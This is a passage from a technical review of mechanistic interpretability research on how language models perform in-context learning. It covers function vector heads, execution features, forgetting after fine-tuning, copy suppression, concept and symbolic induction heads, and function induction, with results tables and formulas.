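| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.0% |

This division partly follows from the method, since the execution features came from vectors saved at arrows. The web text is better evidence because it has no arrows, yet the features still activate before or at the completing word.

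Adding a single execution feature to a zero-shot prompt mostly helped one task or a group of related tasks. Translation tasks shared a general feature, so the model must represent the particular language separately. The main chart of these results makes the effects look more specific than they were, because the researchers set small effects to zero and left out features with weak effects on every task. Subtracting features from prompts with 32 demonstrations had much less specific effects than adding them to zero-shot prompts, and subtracting features unrelated to a task sometimes did considerable damage.

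To test the link between detection and execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired each task's strongest detection feature, in layer 11, with its strongest execution feature, in layer 12. They removed the detection feature's direction, held the attention weights fixed, and measured how much the execution feature's activation fell. The activation fell substantially for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into "-ing" forms. Among the translation tasks, one task's detection feature also affected the other tasks' execution features.

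This ablation kept the attention weights fixed, so it tests what the heads read from the outputs but not which tokens they attend to. In Gemma 2, by contrast, contextualization improved the function vector mainly by changing which tokens the heads attend to. Detection features could also influence attention, which this ablation would miss. The ablation also measures its effect on another feature's activation rather than on the answer, so it does not show how much the answer depends on the link.

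A broader test covers the answer. The researchers ranked features at each type of token by their estimated effect on the loss and kept only the top ones, which form a circuit C. They scored the circuit by its faithfulness:

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m measures performance, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every candidate feature removed. A circuit of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, meaning that it recovered 60% of the performance difference between ∅ and M. Only 10 to 60 nodes were needed for the same score when the researchers restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12. Removing each task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 did little harm to unrelated tasks.

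The search covered only the upper layers, because the method estimates effects poorly in the early ones, so how detection features form remains an open question. The name "execution feature" also overstates the evidence, since these features resemble triggers more than procedures. A feature that activates on "and" before the second word of a pair indicates that an antonym should follow, but the model still needs the query to find the right one.

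### Forgetting a task or failing to activate it

If the vector is a trigger, a model could lose the trigger for a task but still be able to carry out the task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that this mostly explains why fine-tuning makes a model worse at older tasks. They start from the Bayesian account and treat the function vector as the model's internal counterpart of the latent concept, θ. On this view, the trigger is P(θ | x), which task the input x activates, and execution is P(y | x, θ), how the model carries out that task.

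They fine-tuned four chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on sequences of five classification or generation tasks. They then tested abilities the models already had, such as choosing the right ending for a passage in the HellaSwag dataset. After a sequence of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 57.9% to 47.4% with no demonstrations, and from 59.0% to 24.2% with five, which is about what guessing among four endings would give. Demonstrations now lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model no longer inferred the task from them properly.

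Forgetting also tended to accompany changes in the function vector. Jiang and colleagues compared each task's vector before and after fine-tuning, using 40 measurements per task. On three of the four tasks, performance was lower when the two vectors were less similar. On the fourth, counting objects, they saw little forgetting and no clear relationship. The distance between the old and new weights predicted forgetting less well than vector similarity did.

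The interventions give stronger evidence. In one set of tests, adding HellaSwag's function vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score by an average of 7.3 points. In another case, subtracting the vector for the most recently trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. A single added vector could not supply a computation that the later layers had lost, so at least part of the ability must have survived. The subtraction result also suggests that the new task was interfering, since the subtracted vector did not come from HellaSwag examples.

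But neither intervention shows that execution was undamaged. The added vector's score is the best from five layers, measured on 190 test questions. A function vector also improved the original Llama 2 7B Chat's zero-shot accuracy on a version of CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, so some of the gain after fine-tuning could come from a clearer cue rather than a repair. Telling the two apart would require measuring the vector's benefit on the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

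The fine-tuning method also favours the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues trained small additions to the attention heads' query and value matrices and left all other weights frozen. If MLPs do much of the computation that produces the answer, as Merullo and colleagues found for capital cities in GPT-2 Medium, this method could not change the weights involved in that computation. Fine-tuning every weight might damage execution more. *HyperRepair* (2026), a later study of recovering lost abilities, interprets this and related work more cautiously, as evidence that some declines reflect how a model accesses what it has retained.

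Jiang and colleagues also used the idea to reduce forgetting. They trained with the loss

ℓ = ℓ_LM + α₁ ℓ_FV + α₂ ℓ_KL

where ℓ_LM is the ordinary training loss. The second term penalises changes in the outputs of the function vector heads. The third keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the previous model when it receives the current task's function vector. After the classification sequence, the average five-shot score of Llama 2 7B Chat was 53.2 with this method and 27.7 without it, compared with 54.4 before fine-tuning.

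The method sometimes made the new tasks harder to learn. In one combination with an older technique, it lowered the average score on those tasks from 54.2 to 45.5. The method's success on older tasks is useful but is weak evidence for the division between trigger and execution, because the third term constrains the model's whole output, not only the choice of task.

### Heads that oppose the correct answer

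The AIE search looks for heads that make the correct answer more likely. Other heads may respond to the same demonstrations and make that answer less likely. In the June 2026 preprint *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang looked for both kinds in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

Each prompt contains four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 with labels, then a fifth pair:

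3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The hidden rule here is that the label is A if the sum exceeds 7, so the answer is A. This rule belongs to a family that Wang calls hierarchical, which also includes rules based on whether the first number exceeds 3, whether the second exceeds 3, and whether the two are equal. In the modular family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Four demonstrations sometimes fit more than one rule. In the example, they fit "the second number exceeds 3" equally well, and that rule gives B. A head that pushes towards B on such a prompt opposes the official answer, but it may be applying a reasonable rule that fits the demonstrations.

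Wang first selected heads by direct logit attribution. This projects a head's output onto the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two labels, to estimate how far the head directly favours one over the other. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Let R be the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A head's score is the average of

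d = (R_head − R_corrupted) / (R_clean − R_corrupted)

where R_head comes from the corrupted prompt after restoring the head's direct contribution from the clean one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 1.2 on the clean prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted one. A head that raises it to 0.4 has d = 0.2, and a head that lowers it to 0.1 has d = −0.1.

Wang calls heads with a significant score of at least 0.05 "writers" and those with −0.05 or less "cancellers". The three models and two families give six settings, with 54 supporting and 27 opposing assignments in total. Some heads count twice because they appear in both families. Wang then ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting, by setting the heads' outputs to zero or to their averages on the task. The table shows accuracy:

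| Rules and model | No ablation | Supporting heads: zero / average | Opposing heads: zero / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% / 49.2% | 61.4% / 62.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% / 43.0% | 60.0% / 61.8% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% / 56.2% | 65.4% / 62.8% |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% / 59.6% | 59.0% / 58.4% |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% / 63.4% | 58.2% / 56.4% |
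| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% / 63.0% | 59.8% / 56.0% |

Zeroing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across all six settings, and averaging them raised it in five. Zeroing the supporting heads lowered accuracy in every setting, but averaging them raised it in all three modular settings, even though it lowered the mean of R.

These models barely do the task. No baseline accuracy exceeds what a model would get by always giving the more common label, which is about 61% on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones if every rule and every pair of numbers is equally likely. On the modular rules, the 1B model without its supporting heads scores 31.2%, close to the 29% it would get by always giving the less common label. Ablation may therefore change accuracy partly by shifting the model's general preference for one label, without changing how well it applies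 the rule.

The opposing heads respond to the prompt's content. For 20 of the 27 assignments, most of the direct effect comes from the demonstrations and the query rather than from the formatting or the start of the text. In each setting, Wang took the head with the strongest direct opposition and shuffled the value vectors among the positions it reads, leaving its attention weights unchanged. This removed 52% to 83% of the opposition.

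Whether these heads oppose the correct answer depends on the task. In the 410M model, Wang removed the heads that opposed it on the hierarchical rules, then tested the model on antonyms. The logit of the correct antonym fell by 1.56, so as a group the heads had been supporting it. On capital cities, the group still opposed the correct answer.

### Copy suppression

One known mechanism, copy suppression, makes a head look harmful on a narrow task and useful elsewhere. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes it in head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word already appears. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

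McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing everything from its output except the suppression of tokens that the model was already predicting and that appeared earlier in the text. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head lowers the model's average loss, but on some tasks where the right answer is a word to copy, it makes that answer less likely.

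Copy suppression could explain some of Wang's opposing heads. Both labels appear in the demonstrations, so a head that suppresses repeated tokens would push against whichever label the model currently favours. In the 410M model, the strongest opposing head gets almost all of its negative effect from the positions of the demonstrated labels. For 23 of the 27 assignments, a supporting head is in an earlier layer and could produce the prediction that the later head suppresses. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

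This explanation is unlikely to cover all the opposing heads. As a group, they attend 9 to 17 percentage points less to the demonstrated labels than the supporting heads do, and more to the formatting. The group from the hierarchical rules also opposes the correct capital city, which normally does not appear earlier in the prompt. A direct test would measure whether an opposing head's attention to a label rises when earlier layers predict that label more strongly.

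### Average effects and roles

Wang's heads are only candidates for function vector heads, because direct attribution and the AIE measure different effects. Direct attribution would miss a head that has a high AIE because it passes information to later layers, if that head does not directly favour either label. An opposing head would tend to have a negative AIE on the task it opposes, so a function vector built from the heads with the highest AIE would normally leave it out. Wang's results therefore do not show that ordinary function vectors contain heads that work against each other.

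They do show that a score near zero can result from large effects that cancel. On the hierarchical rules in the 410M model, removing the supporting heads lowered R by 0.25, removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A single head's effects can also cancel across tasks. If patching in a head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.04 on antonyms and lowered it by 0.04 on another task, its AIE over the two tasks would be zero. Reporting each task's AIE with its sign would reveal such a head.

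Ranking heads by the size of their effect and ignoring the sign can also find mostly opposing heads on one kind of rule and mostly supporting heads on another. Wang ranked heads by how much replacing each with its average changed the output. On the hierarchical rules, the top 20 heads included 64% of the opposing assignments and 4% of the supporting ones. On the modular rules, they included 8% of the opposing assignments and 59% of the supporting ones.

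The mean of R and accuracy can also change in opposite directions. When Wang removed both groups from the 410M model on the modular rules, the mean of R fell by 0.14 while accuracy rose by 8.4 points. This can happen when R rises just enough to change the answer on many prompts but falls so much on a few others that the mean drops.

Copy suppression, like backup heads, can make ablation understate a head's contribution. If an experimenter removes the heads that copy a word, a copy-suppressing head has less to suppress and stops lowering that word's logit. In a task where GPT-2 small must pick the right name from a sentence, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's compensation for lost copying heads to two copy-suppressing heads.

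## Heads for concepts and abstract rules

Ordinary induction heads and copy-suppressing heads both act on single tokens, which is not enough for many tasks. A French phrase of four tokens may have an English translation of two, so a model cannot translate it one token at a time. In other tasks, the words are arbitrary and the model has to follow the pattern in which they repeat. In 2025 and 2026, several groups described heads that seem to handle such cases.

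### Copying a word's meaning

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, propose that models copy text by two parallel routes. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The idea comes from the psychology of reading, where some patients with brain injuries can still grasp a word's meaning but not its letters. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot". (A "concept" here is the meaning of a word, whereas the concept vectors described earlier represent a relation.)

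To isolate the two kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues used prompts that contain a sequence of random tokens, then a word of several tokens such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), then the same random tokens again and "w". In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so nothing indicates which word should follow. They took each head's output at the last random token before the final "w", patched it into the corrupted prompt, and measured the effect on the word's second token, c₂:

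score = average over words of [P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted)]

The patched position predicts "w", so a head that copies only the next token should have little effect on "ax", which comes one step later, while a head that copies the whole word should make "ax" more likely. For token induction heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

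Researchers scored every attention head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B for both concept induction and token induction. Few heads ranked near the top on both, and the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Concept induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads were more scattered. For example, "windowpane" is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When a model is about to repeat the word, its token induction heads attend to "window" and its concept induction heads attend to "ane". Earlier studies had found that models store a word's meaning at its last token.

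The effects of single heads are tiny. The top concept induction head in Llama 2 7B raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, and that is about ten times the score of the next head. Ablating many heads at once gives clearer evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the beginning of a matching list, which might contain translations, antonyms or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with their averages on ordinary text. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

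| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

Models can still copy English words after either ablation because either route can copy them. Without 32 of its token induction heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other models also changed the code or failed to finish it, but none wrote a correct equivalent.

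The separation is weaker in some cases. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token induction heads also impaired performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in this model, which was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. In OLMo 2, some of the top concept induction heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, much as many function vector heads begin as induction heads. But concept induction heads do not seem to need strong copying to develop, because Şahin and colleagues found them in the Hapax model too.

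### Meaning and language

In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has the highest AIE by a large margin, but the two scores are only weakly correlated across all heads. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of the two groups of heads between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B to test whether the groups have the same role.

One prompt translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Patching the top 80 concept induction heads from the first prompt into the second made the model output "child" in Chinese. Patching function vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one instead made the model translate the second prompt's word into English. Concept induction heads therefore seem to carry the word's meaning, and function vector heads the output language.

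The contrast is less clear than these two examples suggest, because they come from different sets of languages. Function vector heads did not switch the output to Italian in the Spanish-Italian case. They worked best in the French-English case, where patching concept induction heads worked least well. English may be an easier language to switch to.

The AIE search is also likely to miss heads that carry word meanings, because averaging over prompts dilutes a head's effect on any particular word. A head could be essential for translating "child" and still score low. Ablating either the heads that carry word meanings or the heads that carry the task damages translation, which depends on both.

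### Choosing which occurrence to copy

Some induction heads copy single tokens but use a longer context to select them. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, matching only "San" does not determine which name comes next. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) tests such cases in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Its sequences combine chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second.

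The models learned to predict these sequences. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to all successors. Ablating every induction head reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy and eliminated most of the largest model's accuracy.

The later heads depend on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, which gather information about preceding tokens. A linear decoder applied to the output of one such head in the 1.5B model detected with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk matched the previous one. After the researchers ablated this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to successors, but almost completely lost its ability to choose the right context. These heads take a run of tokens as input but still output a token from the prompt, so they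 could not produce an antonym that the prompt does not contain.

### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which word meanings are useless. (This is a different group from the one that studied lexical task heads.) Each example has three tokens and follows one of two rules. Under ABA the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Here is a prompt for ABA:

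cup, door, cup
moon, fish, moon
salt, lamp,

The answer is "salt". Llama 3 70B gets 95% of such prompts right after two examples, although the tokens are random and seldom occur together in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

| Heads | Layers | Where they act in the example | What they read | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | The second "cup" and the second "moon" | The matching first token | "Same as the first item", or A |
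| Symbolic induction | Middle | The separator after "lamp" | The third item of each complete example | "The next item is A" |
| Retrieval | Late | The separator after "lamp" | "salt", which is A in this line | The token "salt" |

In the first stage, the query and key at the two "cup" positions match because the tokens are the same, but the value the head copies is mainly the position within the example. This could turn a specific word into a variable. The last stage turns the variable back into a word.

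To test this, Yang and colleagues had to separate a variable from the token that fills it. They paired the prompt above with one that follows ABB and reverses the first two tokens of every line: "door, cup, cup", "fish, moon, moon" and "lamp, salt,". The answer to both prompts is "salt", but it is the first item in one and the second in the other. Suppose they patch a head's output at the final separator from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the token "salt", the answer should stay the same. If it carries "the second item", the answer should move towards "lamp". The score is the change in the difference between the two logits:

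s = [logit(lamp) − logit(salt)] after patching − [logit(lamp) − logit(salt)] before patching

The researchers found the symbol abstraction heads by patching at the third item of each complete example, and the symbolic induction heads by patching at the final separator. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and reversed only the last two tokens, so patching a head that carries the answer itself should move the output towards "lamp".

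The heads with the highest scores also attended where the account predicts. Ablating any one of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas the researchers had to ablate almost all of the control heads to do the same. Outputs of the first two groups were more similar for the same variable than for different ones, but they also kept some information about the particular token, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) later reported that three heads in the first layer of its own model had the same signatures as symbol abstraction heads.

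Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with AIE (r = 0.82) and hardly at all with ordinary induction scores (r = 0.13). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. This is plausible, since prompts made of random tokens have only the rule in common. But they computed the AIE on ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation does not show that the same heads carry information about other kinds of task, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities.

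### Injecting a rule into Gemma 2 2B

If symbolic induction heads produce a function vector, injecting that vector should substitute for their output, but the retrieval heads should still be needed to find the token. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B using prompts of only two tokens, such as "salt, lamp,", so that nothing in them indicated a rule.

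Wessel chose heads with the three-stage test instead of the AIE. The vector for each rule is the sum of 29 heads' average outputs on prompts with ten examples, which is a large share of the model's 208 heads. Wessel multiplied it by 25 and added it at layer 12 of 26. The table shows how often the model followed the rule in 200 prompts:

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 11.0% |
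| Vector added | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads ablated | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Vector added, 9 retrieval heads ablated | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The same two tokens therefore lead to different answers depending on the vector. Since an average over other prompts cannot supply "salt" or "lamp", some later component must retrieve the right word. The large drop without retrieval heads suggests that they do most of the retrieving. Ablating nine random heads for comparison would have made this evidence stronger.

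Ablating the symbolic induction heads has an effect only on ABA. The strongest of these heads are in layers 12 to 17, so they run after the injection and can respond to it. The vector seems to replace them completely on ABB, but they still contribute on ABA. Wessel does not explain this difference.

The main weakness is the scale of the injected vector, which probably pushes the model beyond its usual range. At its ordinary size, the vector raised ABA accuracy only to 2%. Accuracy was 22% at five times that size, 55% at ten times and 86% at 25 times, then fell to 21.5% at 100 times. Wessel chose the layer and scale after trying 30 combinations, and tested the injection in only one model.

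Patching gives more natural evidence, because it uses head outputs at their ordinary size, each in its own layer. Wessel took the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with none. In the version shown here, the two prompts had no tokens in common, so the patch could not carry the answer:

| Model | ABA, before and after | ABB, before and after |
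|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.0%, 23.0% | 7.5%, 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5%, 38.5% | 1.0%, 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.0%, 1.0% | 2.5%, 26.5% |

The effects are smaller than with the enlarged vector, and absent for ABA in Qwen 3 4B. In the other five cases, the heads' outputs can still transfer a rule at ordinary strength to a prompt without examples. Patching the retrieval heads as well, from prompts that ended in the same two tokens, raised accuracy to between 44% and 85%, but the retrieval heads' outputs can contain the answer itself.

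In Gemma 2 2B, Wessel found that accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. The top-scoring heads at each stage stayed mostly the same as examples were added, while their scores grew up to eightfold. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit already present in the weights instead of assembling a new one. The same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head also ranked first on letter puzzles, in which "a b c" becomes "a b d", but the top symbol abstraction heads differed, so the later stages may be more general than the first.

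### Adding one to a sum

A model can also infer a change to a procedure it already knows. Given "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", most people would answer "3+3=" with 7. The task has two steps, ordinary addition and an unexpected "+1". Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found that six language models could do this task and that all of them improved with more examples.

They traced the second step in Gemma 2 9B with path patching, which replaces a value along only one route through the model, such as from one head directly to the output. They ran the model on off-by-one prompts and on ordinary sums, then moved parts of the ordinary run into the off-by-one run. Let F be the logit of the ordinary answer (6) minus that of the off-by-one answer (7). The effect of a replacement is

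r = (F_patched − F_off-by-one) / (F_off-by-one − F_ordinary)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is −2 on the off-by-one prompt and 4 on the ordinary one. A replacement that raises F from −2 to −0.5 gives r = 1.5 / −6 = −25%, so it undoes a quarter of the shift. An r of −100% means the model is back to ordinary addition. One head in layer 39 had an r of −27%.

Ye and colleagues describe three groups of heads. At the "3" in "1+1=3", previous-token heads attend to the "=" before it, where the model had already prepared the answer "2". These heads seem to record that the answer was one higher than expected. At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and write the "+1" into the residual stream. Consolidation heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with other information before the output. The arrangement resembles ordinary induction, except that it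 carries forward a function instead of copying a token.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

No single head supplies the whole function. To see each contribution, Ye and colleagues added one head's output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with "3". Here are four of the heads, with the effect for this prompt:

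| Head | General effect for a number x | Effect when x is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 39, head 7 | Raises x + 1 | Raises 4 |
| Layer 32, head 1 | Raises numbers above x | Raises 4 to 9 |
| Layer 28, head 6 | Lowers x − 1 | Lowers 2 |
| Layer 24, head 9 | Lowers x | Lowers 3 |

Only the sum of these effects clearly favours 4 over its neighbours. Nine heads together implemented "+1" for the digits tested, although some contributed far less than others. Examining each head's contribution describes a function vector in more detail than a single total can. For example, a head that only makes "3" less likely appears to perform copy suppression when examined alone.

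The same heads also contribute to other tasks. Ye and colleagues tested adding two to a sum, shifting every multiple-choice answer forward by one letter, shifting each letter two places forward in the alphabet, and adding in base 8. In each case, replacing the six heads' outputs greatly reduced accuracy and made the model give the unmodified answer more often. The model kept some accuracy on the two letter tasks, so other heads must contribute to those.

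In base-8 addition, the six heads can supply a shift, but the model mostly fails to determine when to apply it. The sum 25 + 16 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic and 43 in base 8, so the ordinary answer needs 2 added to its last digit. But 60 + 16 is 76 in both systems and needs no change, and some other sums need a change in both digits. When no change was needed, the model correctly left the sum alone in 93% of cases. It made the right change in 14% of cases where only the last digit needed changing and 16% of cases where both did. When the six heads' outputs were replaced, the model never changed the sum.

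Ye and colleagues do not claim that function induction extends beyond two-step tasks that end in a shift. Even in off-by-one addition, their circuit does not account for all of the behaviour.

### A shared workspace

A function vector specifies an operation, but the model also needs the input in a form that the operation can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic argue that a small part of a model's internal activity is available for many different uses, like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

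The Jacobian lens measures the average causal effect of an activation on a model's later output over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The resulting set of representations is called the J-space. A commentary on the work by Dehaene and Naccache places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

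*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a post summarising the findings, uses "France" as an example. Once this concept is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. In the main causal test, the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space. Claude still conversed normally, with correct grammar and simple facts, but lost what the post calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

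If this result holds in other models, it could explain how one function vector works on so many inputs. The vector would select the operation, and the workspace would supply "France" in a format that every operation can use. However, according to the post, recalling simple facts does not require the J-space. Naming a capital city is this kind of recall, so the simplest tasks in this literature may bypass the J-space. Researchers could check by blocking the J-space in an open model while injecting a function vector for capital cities. If the vector still worked, its input would not be coming from the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which makes such a test more practical.

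### One mechanism or several

The case for a single mechanism is strongest for symbolic induction heads and function vector heads. Both act at the last token, attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, and carry information that transfers to new inputs. They also appear in similar layers of Gemma 2 2B. The four symbolic induction heads that Wessel found ranked near the top at every number of examples are in layers 12, 14 and 15, and the five heads with a high AIE on all of Bakalova and colleagues' word tasks are in layers 12 to 15. Those layers contain 32 heads, so the two lists could still be quite different. Comparing them head by head would show how much they overlap.

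The case for treating concept induction heads as separate is stronger. They carry the content that a task works on, and patching them changes that content without changing the output language. But the same head ranks first in both rankings in the Llama models, which shows that one head can contribute to both jobs. The separation is therefore between two kinds of information more than between two sets of heads.

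Function induction is the hardest case. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function vector heads that Todd and colleagues reported are all before layer 20, so the two sets don't overlap. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads are a special kind of function vector head, which the model uses when an early step has to finish before a later one can begin. But the two groups used different tasks as well as different methods. Todd and colleagues ranked heads on tasks such as antonyms and capital cities, which don't involve a "+1" step. An AIE search on off-by-one prompts might well select the function induction heads, since the behaviour disappears without them. The lack of overlap would then reflect the choice of tasks.

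Symbolic induction and function induction also follow the same steps. Earlier heads record a relation at each example's answer, later heads collect it at the last token, and the remaining layers turn it into an output. Bakalova and colleagues describe a similar order for word tasks, with contextualization before aggregation. A model could learn these steps once and reuse the same heads, or learn them several times in different layers. To find out which, researchers could score every head in one model by all of these methods, then ablate each group of heads and test the model on all of the tasks. If ablating the symbolic induction heads left off-by-one addition intact, and ablating the function induction heads left ABA intact, the model would have separate mechanisms that follow the same steps.
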